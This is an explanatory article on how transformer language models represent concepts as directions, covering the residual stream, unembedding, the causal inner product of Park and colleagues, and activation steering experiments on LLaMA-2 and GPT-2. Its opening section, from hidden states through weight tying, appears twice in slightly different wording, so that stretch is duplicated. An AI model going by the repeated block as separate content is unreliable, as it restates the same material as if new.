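# How transformers represent concepts geometrically from layer to layer, and how those representations are steered

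## Hidden states, the unembedding matrix and what steering does

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Internally it computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and many researchers have studied how the positions of these vectors relate to the meaning of the text. Many of the relationships they have found are geometric. Texts about women and texts about men give vectors that differ along roughly one direction, some families of concepts sit at the corners of a triangle or tetrahedron, and the days of the week lie around a loop. If a concept has a location of this kind, researchers can steer the model by moving a vector towards that location while the model runs, then see whether the output changes to match. People use steering to control models and to check whether a pattern in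 the vectors affects what the model writes.

### From a token to a probability

Most current chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and the vectors that represent them at 768 to 8,192 dimensions, so there are far more tokens than dimensions in which to separate them.

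Take the token "my" at the end of "He is my". The first step is a table lookup. The embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and the row for "my" becomes the first hidden state, h₀, at that position. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, sometimes a dozen, sometimes a hundred. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the step from one layer to the next as

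hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

where Fᵢ stands for everything layer i computes. The important part is the plus sign: a layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. Fᵢ itself has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "my" comes to reflect that the sentence began with "He". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream, a name still in use. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative. They also note that the individual coordinates have no special status. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before.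 This is a good reason to look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful individual coordinates.

After the last layer, a normalisation step produces the final state, λ. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The newer RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add an offset. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices, so for most purposes normalisation means dividing the vector by a single number that depends on the vector.

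Now the model needs a score for each token. The unembedding matrix holds one vector γ per vocabulary token, and a token's score, its logit, is the dot product λ·γ. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(λ·γ) / Z

with Z the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here. For two tokens a and b, the logarithm of P(a)/P(b) is λ·(γₐ − γ_b), and adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing.

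Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not undo the embedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, and the best it can do is predict which token usually follows, such as "Obama" after "Barack", whereas an inverse would return "Barack".

Many models nonetheless use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a practice called weight tying. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 do this, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep two matrices.

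## Hidden states, the unembedding matrix and what steering does

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and many researchers study how the positions of those vectors relate to the meaning of the text. Texts about women and texts about men give vectors that differ along roughly one direction, some families of concepts sit at the corners of a triangle or tetrahedron, and the days of the week lie around a loop. If a concept has such a location, a researcher can steer the model by moving a vector towards it while the model runs, and see whether the output changes to match. People use steering to control models and to test whether a pattern in the vectors affects what the model writes.

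### From a token to a probability

Most current chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 dimensions for the vectors that represent them, so a model must distinguish far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions.

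Take the token "my" at the end of "He is my". The first step is a table lookup. The embedding matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and the row for "my" becomes the first hidden state, h₀, at that position. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and around a hundred in a large one. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the step from one layer to the next as

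hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

where Fᵢ stands for everything layer i computes. The plus sign matters most: a layer adds to the vector and never replaces it. Fᵢ itself has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "my" comes to reflect that the sentence began with "He". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, now its usual name. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative. The individual coordinates have no special status, because the model behaves exactly the same if the whole space is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. That is a good reason to look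 for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful single numbers.

A normalisation step follows the last layer. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm is similar but doesn't subtract the mean or add an offset. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, so for most purposes normalisation means dividing the vector by a single number that depends on the vector. The result is the final state, λ.

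Now the model needs a score for each token. The unembedding matrix holds one vector γ per vocabulary token, and a token's score, its logit, is the dot product λ·γ. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(λ·γ) / Z

with Z the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here. For two tokens a and b, the logarithm of P(a)/P(b) is λ·(γ(a) − γ(b)), and adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing.

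Despite its name, the unembedding matrix at the end of a transformer does not invert the embedding matrix at the start. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers, so it embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best this model can do is predict which token usually follows, such as "Obama" after "Barack", whereas an inverse would return "Barack".

Many models nonetheless use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models that do this, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that use two matrices. The choice mostly depends on model size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share the matrix, while those with 8 billion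 or more do not. Sharing saves a larger fraction of the parameters in a small model. The two matrices make up more than 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, compared with about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

The geometry of token vectors can depend on which matrix they come from. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with tied input and output matrices and one with untied matrices. In the untied run, a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.012 (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles), so a pattern in one matrix need not appear in the other. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix resembled the untied output matrix (0.719) more than the untied input matrix (0.525), so a shared matrix is mainly an unembedding matrix, though it also has to serve as the input matrix.

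### Three words in two dimensions

Real unembedding matrices are too big to picture, but a toy version shows most of what matters. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, discuss the context "He is my" with "father", "mother" and "friend" as possible next words. Suppose these three are the entire vocabulary, vectors have just two coordinates, and the final state after "He is my" is λ = (−1, 1). Give the words the following unembedding vectors:

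| Token | γ | Logit λ·γ | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−1, 1) | 2 | 7.389 | 87.6% |
| mother | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 11.8% |
| friend | (2, −1) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.6% |

The logit for "father" is (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 2, and the other two logits are calculated the same way. Z is the sum of the fourth column, 8.439. Dividing each entry in that column by Z gives the probabilities.

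"Father" and "mother" differ only in the first coordinate, so the male-to-female direction in this tiny model is the step from "father" to "mother", which is (2, 0), or straight to the right. "Friend" has no gender, but it lies further to the right than "mother", so pushing λ to the right to get "mother" raises the logit of "friend" twice as fast as that of "mother".

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors in the input layer of an earlier kind of language model and found that each relationship between words had its own characteristic offset. The best-known example is King − Man + Woman, which gives a vector very close to Queen. Guha tried the same calculation on the embedding matrix of a modern decoder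 model. After he excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women", "queen" and "girl" were both among the 40 nearest tokens, though "queen" did not come first. This is far better than chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but the match is much looser than the equation suggests.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to hidden states. In the version that Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, set out, a hidden state is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions,

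h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where the directions v are nearly at right angles to one another and each weight α gives the strength of one concept in the current text. To read a concept, project h − b onto its direction. To change it, move h along that direction. The hypothesis has three distinct formal senses (about differences between words, about reading and about intervening), and it also comes in two strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, on which all or nearly all are. Steering doesn't need the strong one. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that linearity which is only approximate, or holds only locally, can still make steering useful.

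How does one find the direction? The simplest way is to collect two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, run the model on all of them, and record the hidden state at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Early versions of steering used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Most researchers now average over many pairs, which cancels much of what is peculiar to any one pair.

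The other standard tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of the concept as

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

with its own fitted offset b. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labelled examples as well as possible, and w then serves as the concept direction.

A difference of means and a linear probe can give quite different vectors. The difference of means runs from the centre of one cloud of points to the centre of the other and ignores the shape of the clouds. A probe is trained to separate the clouds, so it gives little weight to noisy coordinates, even where the concept shifts them a lot. If the two clouds are bell-shaped with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal probe vector w is Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means. This w is the right vector for classifying, but not necessarily the right one to add to a hidden state when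 steering.

Karlekar and colleagues took hidden states at layer 10 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for subjects such as "The boy" and "The boys". They extracted a singular-to-plural direction in two ways, with a difference of means and with a probe. The two directions were about equally good at identifying grammatical number, at 93.3% for the difference of means and 93.2% for the probe. The researchers then used each direction to push the model towards the opposite number, and measured the ratio by which it still favoured the original verb form ("is" after "The boy") over the other one. A ratio below 1 would mean that the push had reversed the preference. The difference of means brought the ratio down to 1.68, while the probe brought it down only to 19.2.

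Those accuracy figures depended on a correlation in the training sentences, where 95% of the plural subjects came with a relative clause and 95% of the singular ones came without. On test sentences without that correlation, accuracy fell to 50.0% and 56.6%, close to chance, so both directions had mostly been tracking sentence structure. Yet on the same sentences, steering with the difference of means reversed the verb preference (a ratio of 0.72), while steering with the probe did not (22.3). So a direction can seem to classify very accurately but steer badly, and it can still steer when its accuracy is no better than chance. The gap between the two steering ratios depends on the model. For Gemma-2B on the original mix of sentences, they were 2.06 and 2.84.

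### Adding the vector

The basic steering step is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds α times the concept direction v to the hidden state at a chosen layer, and the model then runs the remaining layers as usual. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model. α sets the strength of the steering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives 1 as the usual value when v keeps its original length, which makes the added vector exactly as long as the gap between the two averages. A negative α pushes the hidden state away from the concept, as when Lee and colleagues subtracted a toxicity vector from GPT-2's hidden states to make its output less toxic.

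What the push does to the output is easiest to see at the very end. Add v to the final state λ, and a token's logit becomes

(λ + v)·γ = λ·γ + v·γ

The change in a token's logit is exactly v·γ, whatever the text, so anyone with the unembedding matrix can calculate in advance how a given v will change every token's logit. Changes in probability are harder to predict because all tokens share the same Z. If a token's logit rises by 1 and the others don't change, its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7. That raises a token's probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.6% to only 1.6%. Park and colleagues criticise earlier steering work on these grounds, because it judged success by logit differences.

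All this holds when v is added after the final normalisation. Most steering adds v before it, which makes the new logit (h·γ + v·γ)/s′, where s′ is the scale of the changed vector. Dividing by s′ shrinks v's contribution and, because s′ differs from the old s, also rescales h's contribution to every token's logit. When the push is very large, h contributes little to the logits, and doubling α again barely changes them.

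Researchers often treat s as a constant. Heimersheim cites evidence that it varies little from text to text, except at the first token and at markers for the end of a text. Holding s constant everywhere at once damaged GPT-2 small irreparably. But when he switched off the normalisation layers a few at a time and kept training in between, the model recovered almost completely, with a prediction loss of 3.000 against 2.966 for a comparison model that kept them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for every GPT-2 model up to the largest, whose loss rose by 0.03. In these altered models, the simple formula gives each component's direct effect on the logits exactly. It remains an approximation for larger current models, which still have their normalisation.

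Steering at an earlier layer is a different matter. Suppose the push goes into hᵢ. The addition αv travels down the residual stream to the end, but every remaining layer now receives a changed input and adds a changed output. The total change in the last hidden state is αv plus all of those reactions. For a small push at a single position, calculus gives an estimate of the change there:

change in the last hidden state ≈ αJv

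J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first-order effects of hᵢ on the last hidden state. It is the product of one factor (I + Jₖ) for each remaining layer k. The identity matrix I passes a change in the hidden state straight through, and Jₖ gives the change's first-order effect on what layer k adds. J varies with the text because the layers are not linear, and the estimate can fail altogether when α is large. Attention also spreads the change to later positions.

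The product v·γ can therefore be misleading in the middle of the network, even though it fully determines v's effect at the output. Lopardo and colleagues note that intermediate hidden states often do not share the final layer's coordinate system. A vector at layer 10 may be at right angles to the unembedding vector of "mother" and still make "mother" more likely, because a later layer responds to it.

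## A male-to-female direction and an inner product from the unembedding matrix

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out what it means for a concept to be a direction and which vector to add to change one concept without changing others. Their theory covers only the final state λ and the unembedding vectors γ, not the intermediate layers.

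### Word pairs and three senses of "linear"

Park and his co-authors define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They consider only concepts with two values, and specify each one with pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for male⇒female include "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and "actor" and "actress". These pairs are called counterfactual because the second word is what the model would have output if the concept had taken its other value. The arrow sets the sign of the direction, so female⇒male is the same direction reversed.

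Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the other's value. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, since all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot switch from English to both French and Russian at once.

Researchers had meant at least three things by calling a concept linear. In the subspace sense, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point in the same direction u. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from the model's state. In the intervention sense, adding some vector v changes the concept without changing any causally separable concept.

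The subspace sense leads to the measurement sense in one line. If γ(queen) − γ(king) equals a·u for some positive number a, then

log P(queen)/P(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a(λ·u)

so u is itself a probe. The scale a can differ from pair to pair, but the direction is the same for all of them. This probe also avoids a weakness of trained ones. If most of the French text in a training sample is about men, a trained probe may treat French as a sign of maleness, much as the probes of Karlekar and colleagues tracked relative clauses instead of grammatical number. The direction u comes from word pairs alone, so it cannot pick up a correlation of that kind.

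Intervention is harder. Call the target concept W and some causally separable concept Z, with word directions u(W) and u(Z). Adding v to λ changes the log-odds within W's word pairs in proportion to v·u(W), and within Z's pairs in proportion to v·u(Z). A clean steering vector therefore needs

v·u(W) > 0 and v·u(Z) = 0 for every such Z

and u(W) itself may well fail the second condition. One could instead look for pairs of prompts that change the odds of W and of nothing else, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", and subtract their final states. Such prompts are difficult to find in practice, so Park and colleagues looked for a way to calculate v from the words.

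### Turning a word direction into a steering vector

If u(W) were at right angles to the word direction of every separable concept, it would already be the steering vector. But angles depend on the choice of inner product, and training doesn't pick one. Take a trained model, multiply every γ by some invertible matrix A, and multiply every λ by the inverse transpose of A. Then

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ

and every logit is what it was before. The training loss is the same too, yet the angles between differences of unembedding vectors may have changed completely. Two word directions can be perpendicular in one of these models and nearly parallel in the other, although the two models give identical probabilities for every text.

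The choice therefore needs some other principle. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if causally separable concepts are orthogonal under it. If we write it as xᵀMy, with M symmetric positive definite, then u(W)ᵀM u(Z) = 0 for every separable pair W and Z. Any such M also solves the steering problem if we set v = M u(W). Then v·u(Z) is zero by definition, and v·u(W) = u(W)ᵀM u(W) is positive because M is positive definite.

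That leaves the problem of finding M. Measuring thousands of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary. If someone draws a token at random and reveals that it is French, that says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The draw is from the vocabulary. In running text the two could easily be correlated.) In symbols, the numbers v(W)·γ and v(Z)·γ are uncorrelated across tokens, which means

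v(W)ᵀ Cov(γ) v(Z) = u(W)ᵀ M Cov(γ) M u(Z) = 0

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ this becomes u(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ u(Z) = 0, which is just the orthogonality that M had to provide anyway. So the inner product and the steering vector are

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y and v = Cov(γ)⁻¹ u

Other choices of M also satisfy the two conditions. Given a set of as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, the conditions leave one positive number per dimension free. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1. For the concepts in that set, the choice affects only the length of each steering vector, not its direction.

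For example, suppose vectors have two coordinates and the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1), so tokens vary more along the first coordinate than the second. Let the word directions be u(W) = (2, 1) and u(Z) = (2, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 3, so they are about 53° apart, but their causal inner product is (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0. The converted vector for W is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).

| Vector added to λ | Change in W's logit difference | Change in Z's logit difference |
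|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), converted | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1), unconverted | 5 | 3 |
| (0.8, 0.4), unconverted but shorter | 2 | 1.2 |

The unconverted vector still has a sizeable effect on Z when it is shortened to match the converted vector's effect on W. The conversion removes that effect on Z by shrinking the coordinate along which tokens vary most.

Whitening does the same thing by rescaling the space so that tokens vary equally in every direction. Here it halves the first coordinate of every γ and doubles the first coordinate of every λ. The word directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles in the ordinary sense, and the steering vector (0.5, 1) becomes (1, 1), the same as W's word direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this shared space for words and contexts.

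The formula for v has the same form as the one for an ideal probe, but it does the reverse, turning a vector for reading a concept into one for changing it.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested all this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They collected 27 concepts, mostly from an existing set of word analogies, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Ten are changes to a verb, such as "accept" to "accepted", four are language pairs, and the others include small⇒big, country⇒capital and male⇒female. Every word had to be a single token. This ruled out "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess", and left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept, with 11 for male⇒female. Some tokens are ambiguous, which adds noise. For example, the French word "bas" is also the beginning of "basalt" and "basil", so the same vector represents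 all three.

To test the subspace sense, they held out one word pair at a time, estimated u by averaging the differences of the concept's other pairs, and measured how far the held-out difference extended along u. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with u far better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

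Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to be related concepts. The verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, which makes sense because French and Spanish capitalise words similarly, while German capitalises all its nouns.

The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, with most separable concepts nearly at right angles. But it gave frequent⇒infrequent ("bad" to "terrible") a large overlap with many unrelated concepts, which the causal inner product mostly removed. The dot product also showed little connection between English⇒French and French⇒Spanish, which share French, whereas the causal inner product showed a strong one. The two differed more in Gemma-2B, where only the causal inner product gave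 a sensible pattern. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's weight tying may be the reason.

The French⇒Spanish word direction also worked as a probe. It separated random French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, even though it was computed only from word pairs. As expected, the male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

They tested the interventions on 15 prompts after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". They multiplied each concept's word direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹, scaled the result by a strength α between 0 and 0.4, and added it to λ. The male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed those of "King" over "king". The capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" and barely changed those of "queen" over "king". The French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either.

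After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely word at α = 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. The separation from capitalisation was only approximate, because "Queen" ranked above "queen" at α = 0.1 and below it at 0.2, and a vector with no effect on capitalisation could not have swapped them. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest α put "woman" first and "queen" second. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the odds within a word pair and not the probabilities of all the other words. Park, Nief and colleagues later developed this objection. The experiments also don't compare the results with adding the unconverted u, so they don't show how much the conversion contributed.

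### How training could produce the directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two mechanisms to explain why the step from "king" to "queen" would be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Both operate within a simplified model of text, in which each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

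The first mechanism concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts, and the model has learned the same log-odds of female over male for every word pair in every such context. Then

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for all these contexts. The gap between the two differences is therefore at right angles to every λ of this kind, so within the space that these λ's span, the two differences are the same vector. This is a strict condition, and concepts in real text are often correlated. Jiang and colleagues' simulations produced parallel differences even when the concepts depended on one another, so they looked for another cause.

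When the context shows that the next word must be female, the correct probability for a male word is zero. A softmax never outputs zero, so training keeps increasing the difference between the female and male words' logits. Earlier mathematical work on gradient descent, the standard training method, shows that the difference between the two words' vectors then turns towards the direction that separates "female" contexts from "male" contexts by the widest margin. Every word pair for gender has to separate the same two groups of contexts, so all the difference vectors turn towards the same direction.

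The proof covers only this part of the training problem and holds the context vectors fixed. A second proof covers the case where they are trained too, starting from vectors that are mutually perpendicular and equally long. It shows that the difference between the two contexts also lines up with the differences between the words. If they lined up perfectly in a real model, the word direction and the steering direction would be the same, and no conversion would be needed. This may partly explain why the ordinary dot product did so well on LLaMA-2.

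In simulations with three to seven concepts, word differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 1.00 with each other and 0.97 to 0.99 with context differences. For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues averaged the differences between the model's final states for the same sentences in French and Spanish, and compared the result with the word directions of the 27 concepts. The related language concepts matched best, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

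Whether a linear map can capture a relation also seems to depend on how often the related items occur together in the training data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Merullo and colleagues, who used linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B to predict the hidden state of one item in a relation from that of the other. This tended to work for items that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Nobody has yet established that frequency causes this correlation.

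### Tests of the covariance

The near-right angles between concepts in LLaMA-2 are weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, showed that even random, untrained unembedding vectors have much the same geometry after whitening. The nonzero overlaps are better evidence, because chance is unlikely to make the verb concepts overlap with one another but not with the language pairs, or to align the held-out word pairs.

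There is also some evidence that whitening helps sort word vectors by meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to an unembedding matrix. These networks learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Without whitening, the directions they learned had no coherent meaning.

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) gave the covariance a more demanding test by using it to transfer concept vectors from one language to another inside a model. The usual method is to find the rotation that best matches one set of vectors to the other. If the causal inner product captures the real geometry, whitening both sets before the rotation and undoing the whitening in the target language should help. But whitening might also help simply because it damps a few dominant directions. So they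 also whitened with fake covariance matrices that had the real eigenvalues (the amounts of variance) but random eigenvectors (the directions along which the variance lies).

Across 17 models and 4 language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the fake one did so 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). Both rates are close to chance, so neither kind of whitening helped much with this task, and the real directions were no better than random ones. This is evidence against the covariance as a general-purpose geometry for hidden states. It doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues, whose claim was about changing one output concept without changing another.

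Acharya and colleagues then measured whether concept vectors lie mostly along high-variance or low-variance directions. They sorted the covariance's eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance, calculated how much of each concept vector's squared length fell along each eigenvector, and plotted the running total of squared length against the running total of variance. The curve is a straight diagonal if the two totals grow at the same rate, and it sags below the diagonal if the concept vector lies mostly along low-variance directions. Their "Gini deviation" is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, which is negative when the curve sags.

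Concept directions found by subtracting average hidden states at the final layer had a mean Gini deviation of −0.282, and the deviation was negative in all 17 models. It was also negative for directions from linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which were tested on fewer models. For differences between unembedding vectors, it averaged about +0.07 in four models, compared with −0.10 for random pairs of tokens. So a concept's direction tends to lie along high-variance directions when computed from unembedding vectors, and away from them when computed from hidden states.

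The hidden-state figure needs a baseline, because random vectors score between −0.16 and −0.28 in these models. Concept directions were further into the low-variance end than random vectors of the same length in 13 of the 17 models, and the average difference across all 17 was 0.082. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

This baseline also changes how the layer-by-layer figures look:

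| Place in the network | Mean Gini deviation of concept directions |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | −0.009 |
| Layer 0 | −0.171 |
| Halfway through | −0.295 |
| Final layer | −0.277 |

Acharya and colleagues interpret this as concepts rotating into low-variance directions as the model processes the text. More than half of the change happens by layer 0, the first transformer layer. But random vectors score about −0.20 on average, and this baseline is the same at every depth because the covariance always comes from the unembedding matrix. Concept directions therefore start out much more aligned with high-variance directions than random vectors are, are close to the random baseline after one layer, and are moderately less aligned than random vectors by the middle of the network.

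The opposite signs for words and hidden states are roughly what the causal inner product predicts. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ shrinks a vector most where the variance is highest. In the two-dimensional example, the word direction (2, 1) has 80% of its squared length along the high-variance coordinate, and the steering vector (0.5, 1) has only 20%. The match is only approximate because Acharya and colleagues took the hidden states at the words themselves, while the theory is about the states from which a model predicts those words.

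Acharya and colleagues also split each concept vector into its part along the top 10% of eigenvectors and its part along the bottom 10%, and steered with each separately. They added one part or the other at four middle and late layers and measured the rise in the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, perplexity rose by 4.8% with the high-variance part and 1.8% with the low-variance part. In four of the five models, the high-variance part raised perplexity significantly more at some usable strength, though they chose their definition of "usable" after running the experiment. They also didn't test whether the low-variance part still changes the concept, so it may do less damage only because it has less effect overall.

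### A family of hypotheses

Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these papers are not all about the same hypothesis. A claim about a representation should hold for every equivalent version of it, but researchers rarely say which versions they consider equivalent.

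If we treat two representations as the same whenever an invertible linear transformation plus a shift turns one into the other, we can still claim that the differences between paired words are parallel, because these changes keep parallel lines parallel. We can't claim that two concepts are at right angles, because stretching the space can change angles. Claims about angles require limiting the permitted changes to rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. Claims about lengths, including how large a steering vector has to be, require ruling out rescaling too. Each set of permitted changes gives a different hypothesis, and evidence for one may not support another.

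The choice is also partly constrained, because a claim about a model has to hold for every setting of its weights that computes exactly the same function. For instance, stretching an attention layer's query vectors along one direction and shrinking its key vectors to compensate leaves every output unchanged, so the cosine similarity between two keys depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

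Yao and colleagues also explain why a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of the same length. If an invertible matrix A changes each hidden state h to Ah, a steering vector v must become Av, while a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, so a researcher who adds a probe's weights directly to a hidden state has chosen the ordinary dot product, probably without noticing. When Karlekar and colleagues tried this in GPT-2, the probe steered far worse than the difference of means.

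The causal inner product meets this standard. If every γ becomes Aγ, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and all the A's cancel in the inner product of two word directions. Its value is therefore the same in every version of the model that Park and colleagues' transformation can produce, unlike that of the ordinary dot product. But this follows from the formula and holds even for an untrained matrix, so it doesn't resolve the objection from Golechha and his co-authors. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the angles reflect anything the model has learned.

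Lee and colleagues want claims to be specific enough to be proven wrong. They propose that each claim name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data, and state whether a linear map can read the feature there or whether the model's output also depends on it. The exact feature can matter a great deal. Linear probes trained on a model of the board game Othello were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling white pieces from black ones, but 99% accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

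The layer matters as well. The proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the final state, but probes and steering usually work best near the middle of the network. In one broad study of a 28-layer model, covering features such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the 15th layer was best for both probing and steering. Lee and colleagues list why the middle layers work best as an open problem.

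## Categories as simplices and hierarchies as right angles

The concept male⇒female can be represented by averaging the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen". Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no opposite and therefore no word pairs to average over. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory of the causal inner product to such concepts. They start from a list of tokens for each concept, such as every animal word in the vocabulary.

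### From a list of words to a vector with a length

They work in the whitened space, where the token y has the vector

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean(γ))

Subtracting the mean shifts every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Adding a vector v to the whitened final state raises the logit of y by v·g(y).

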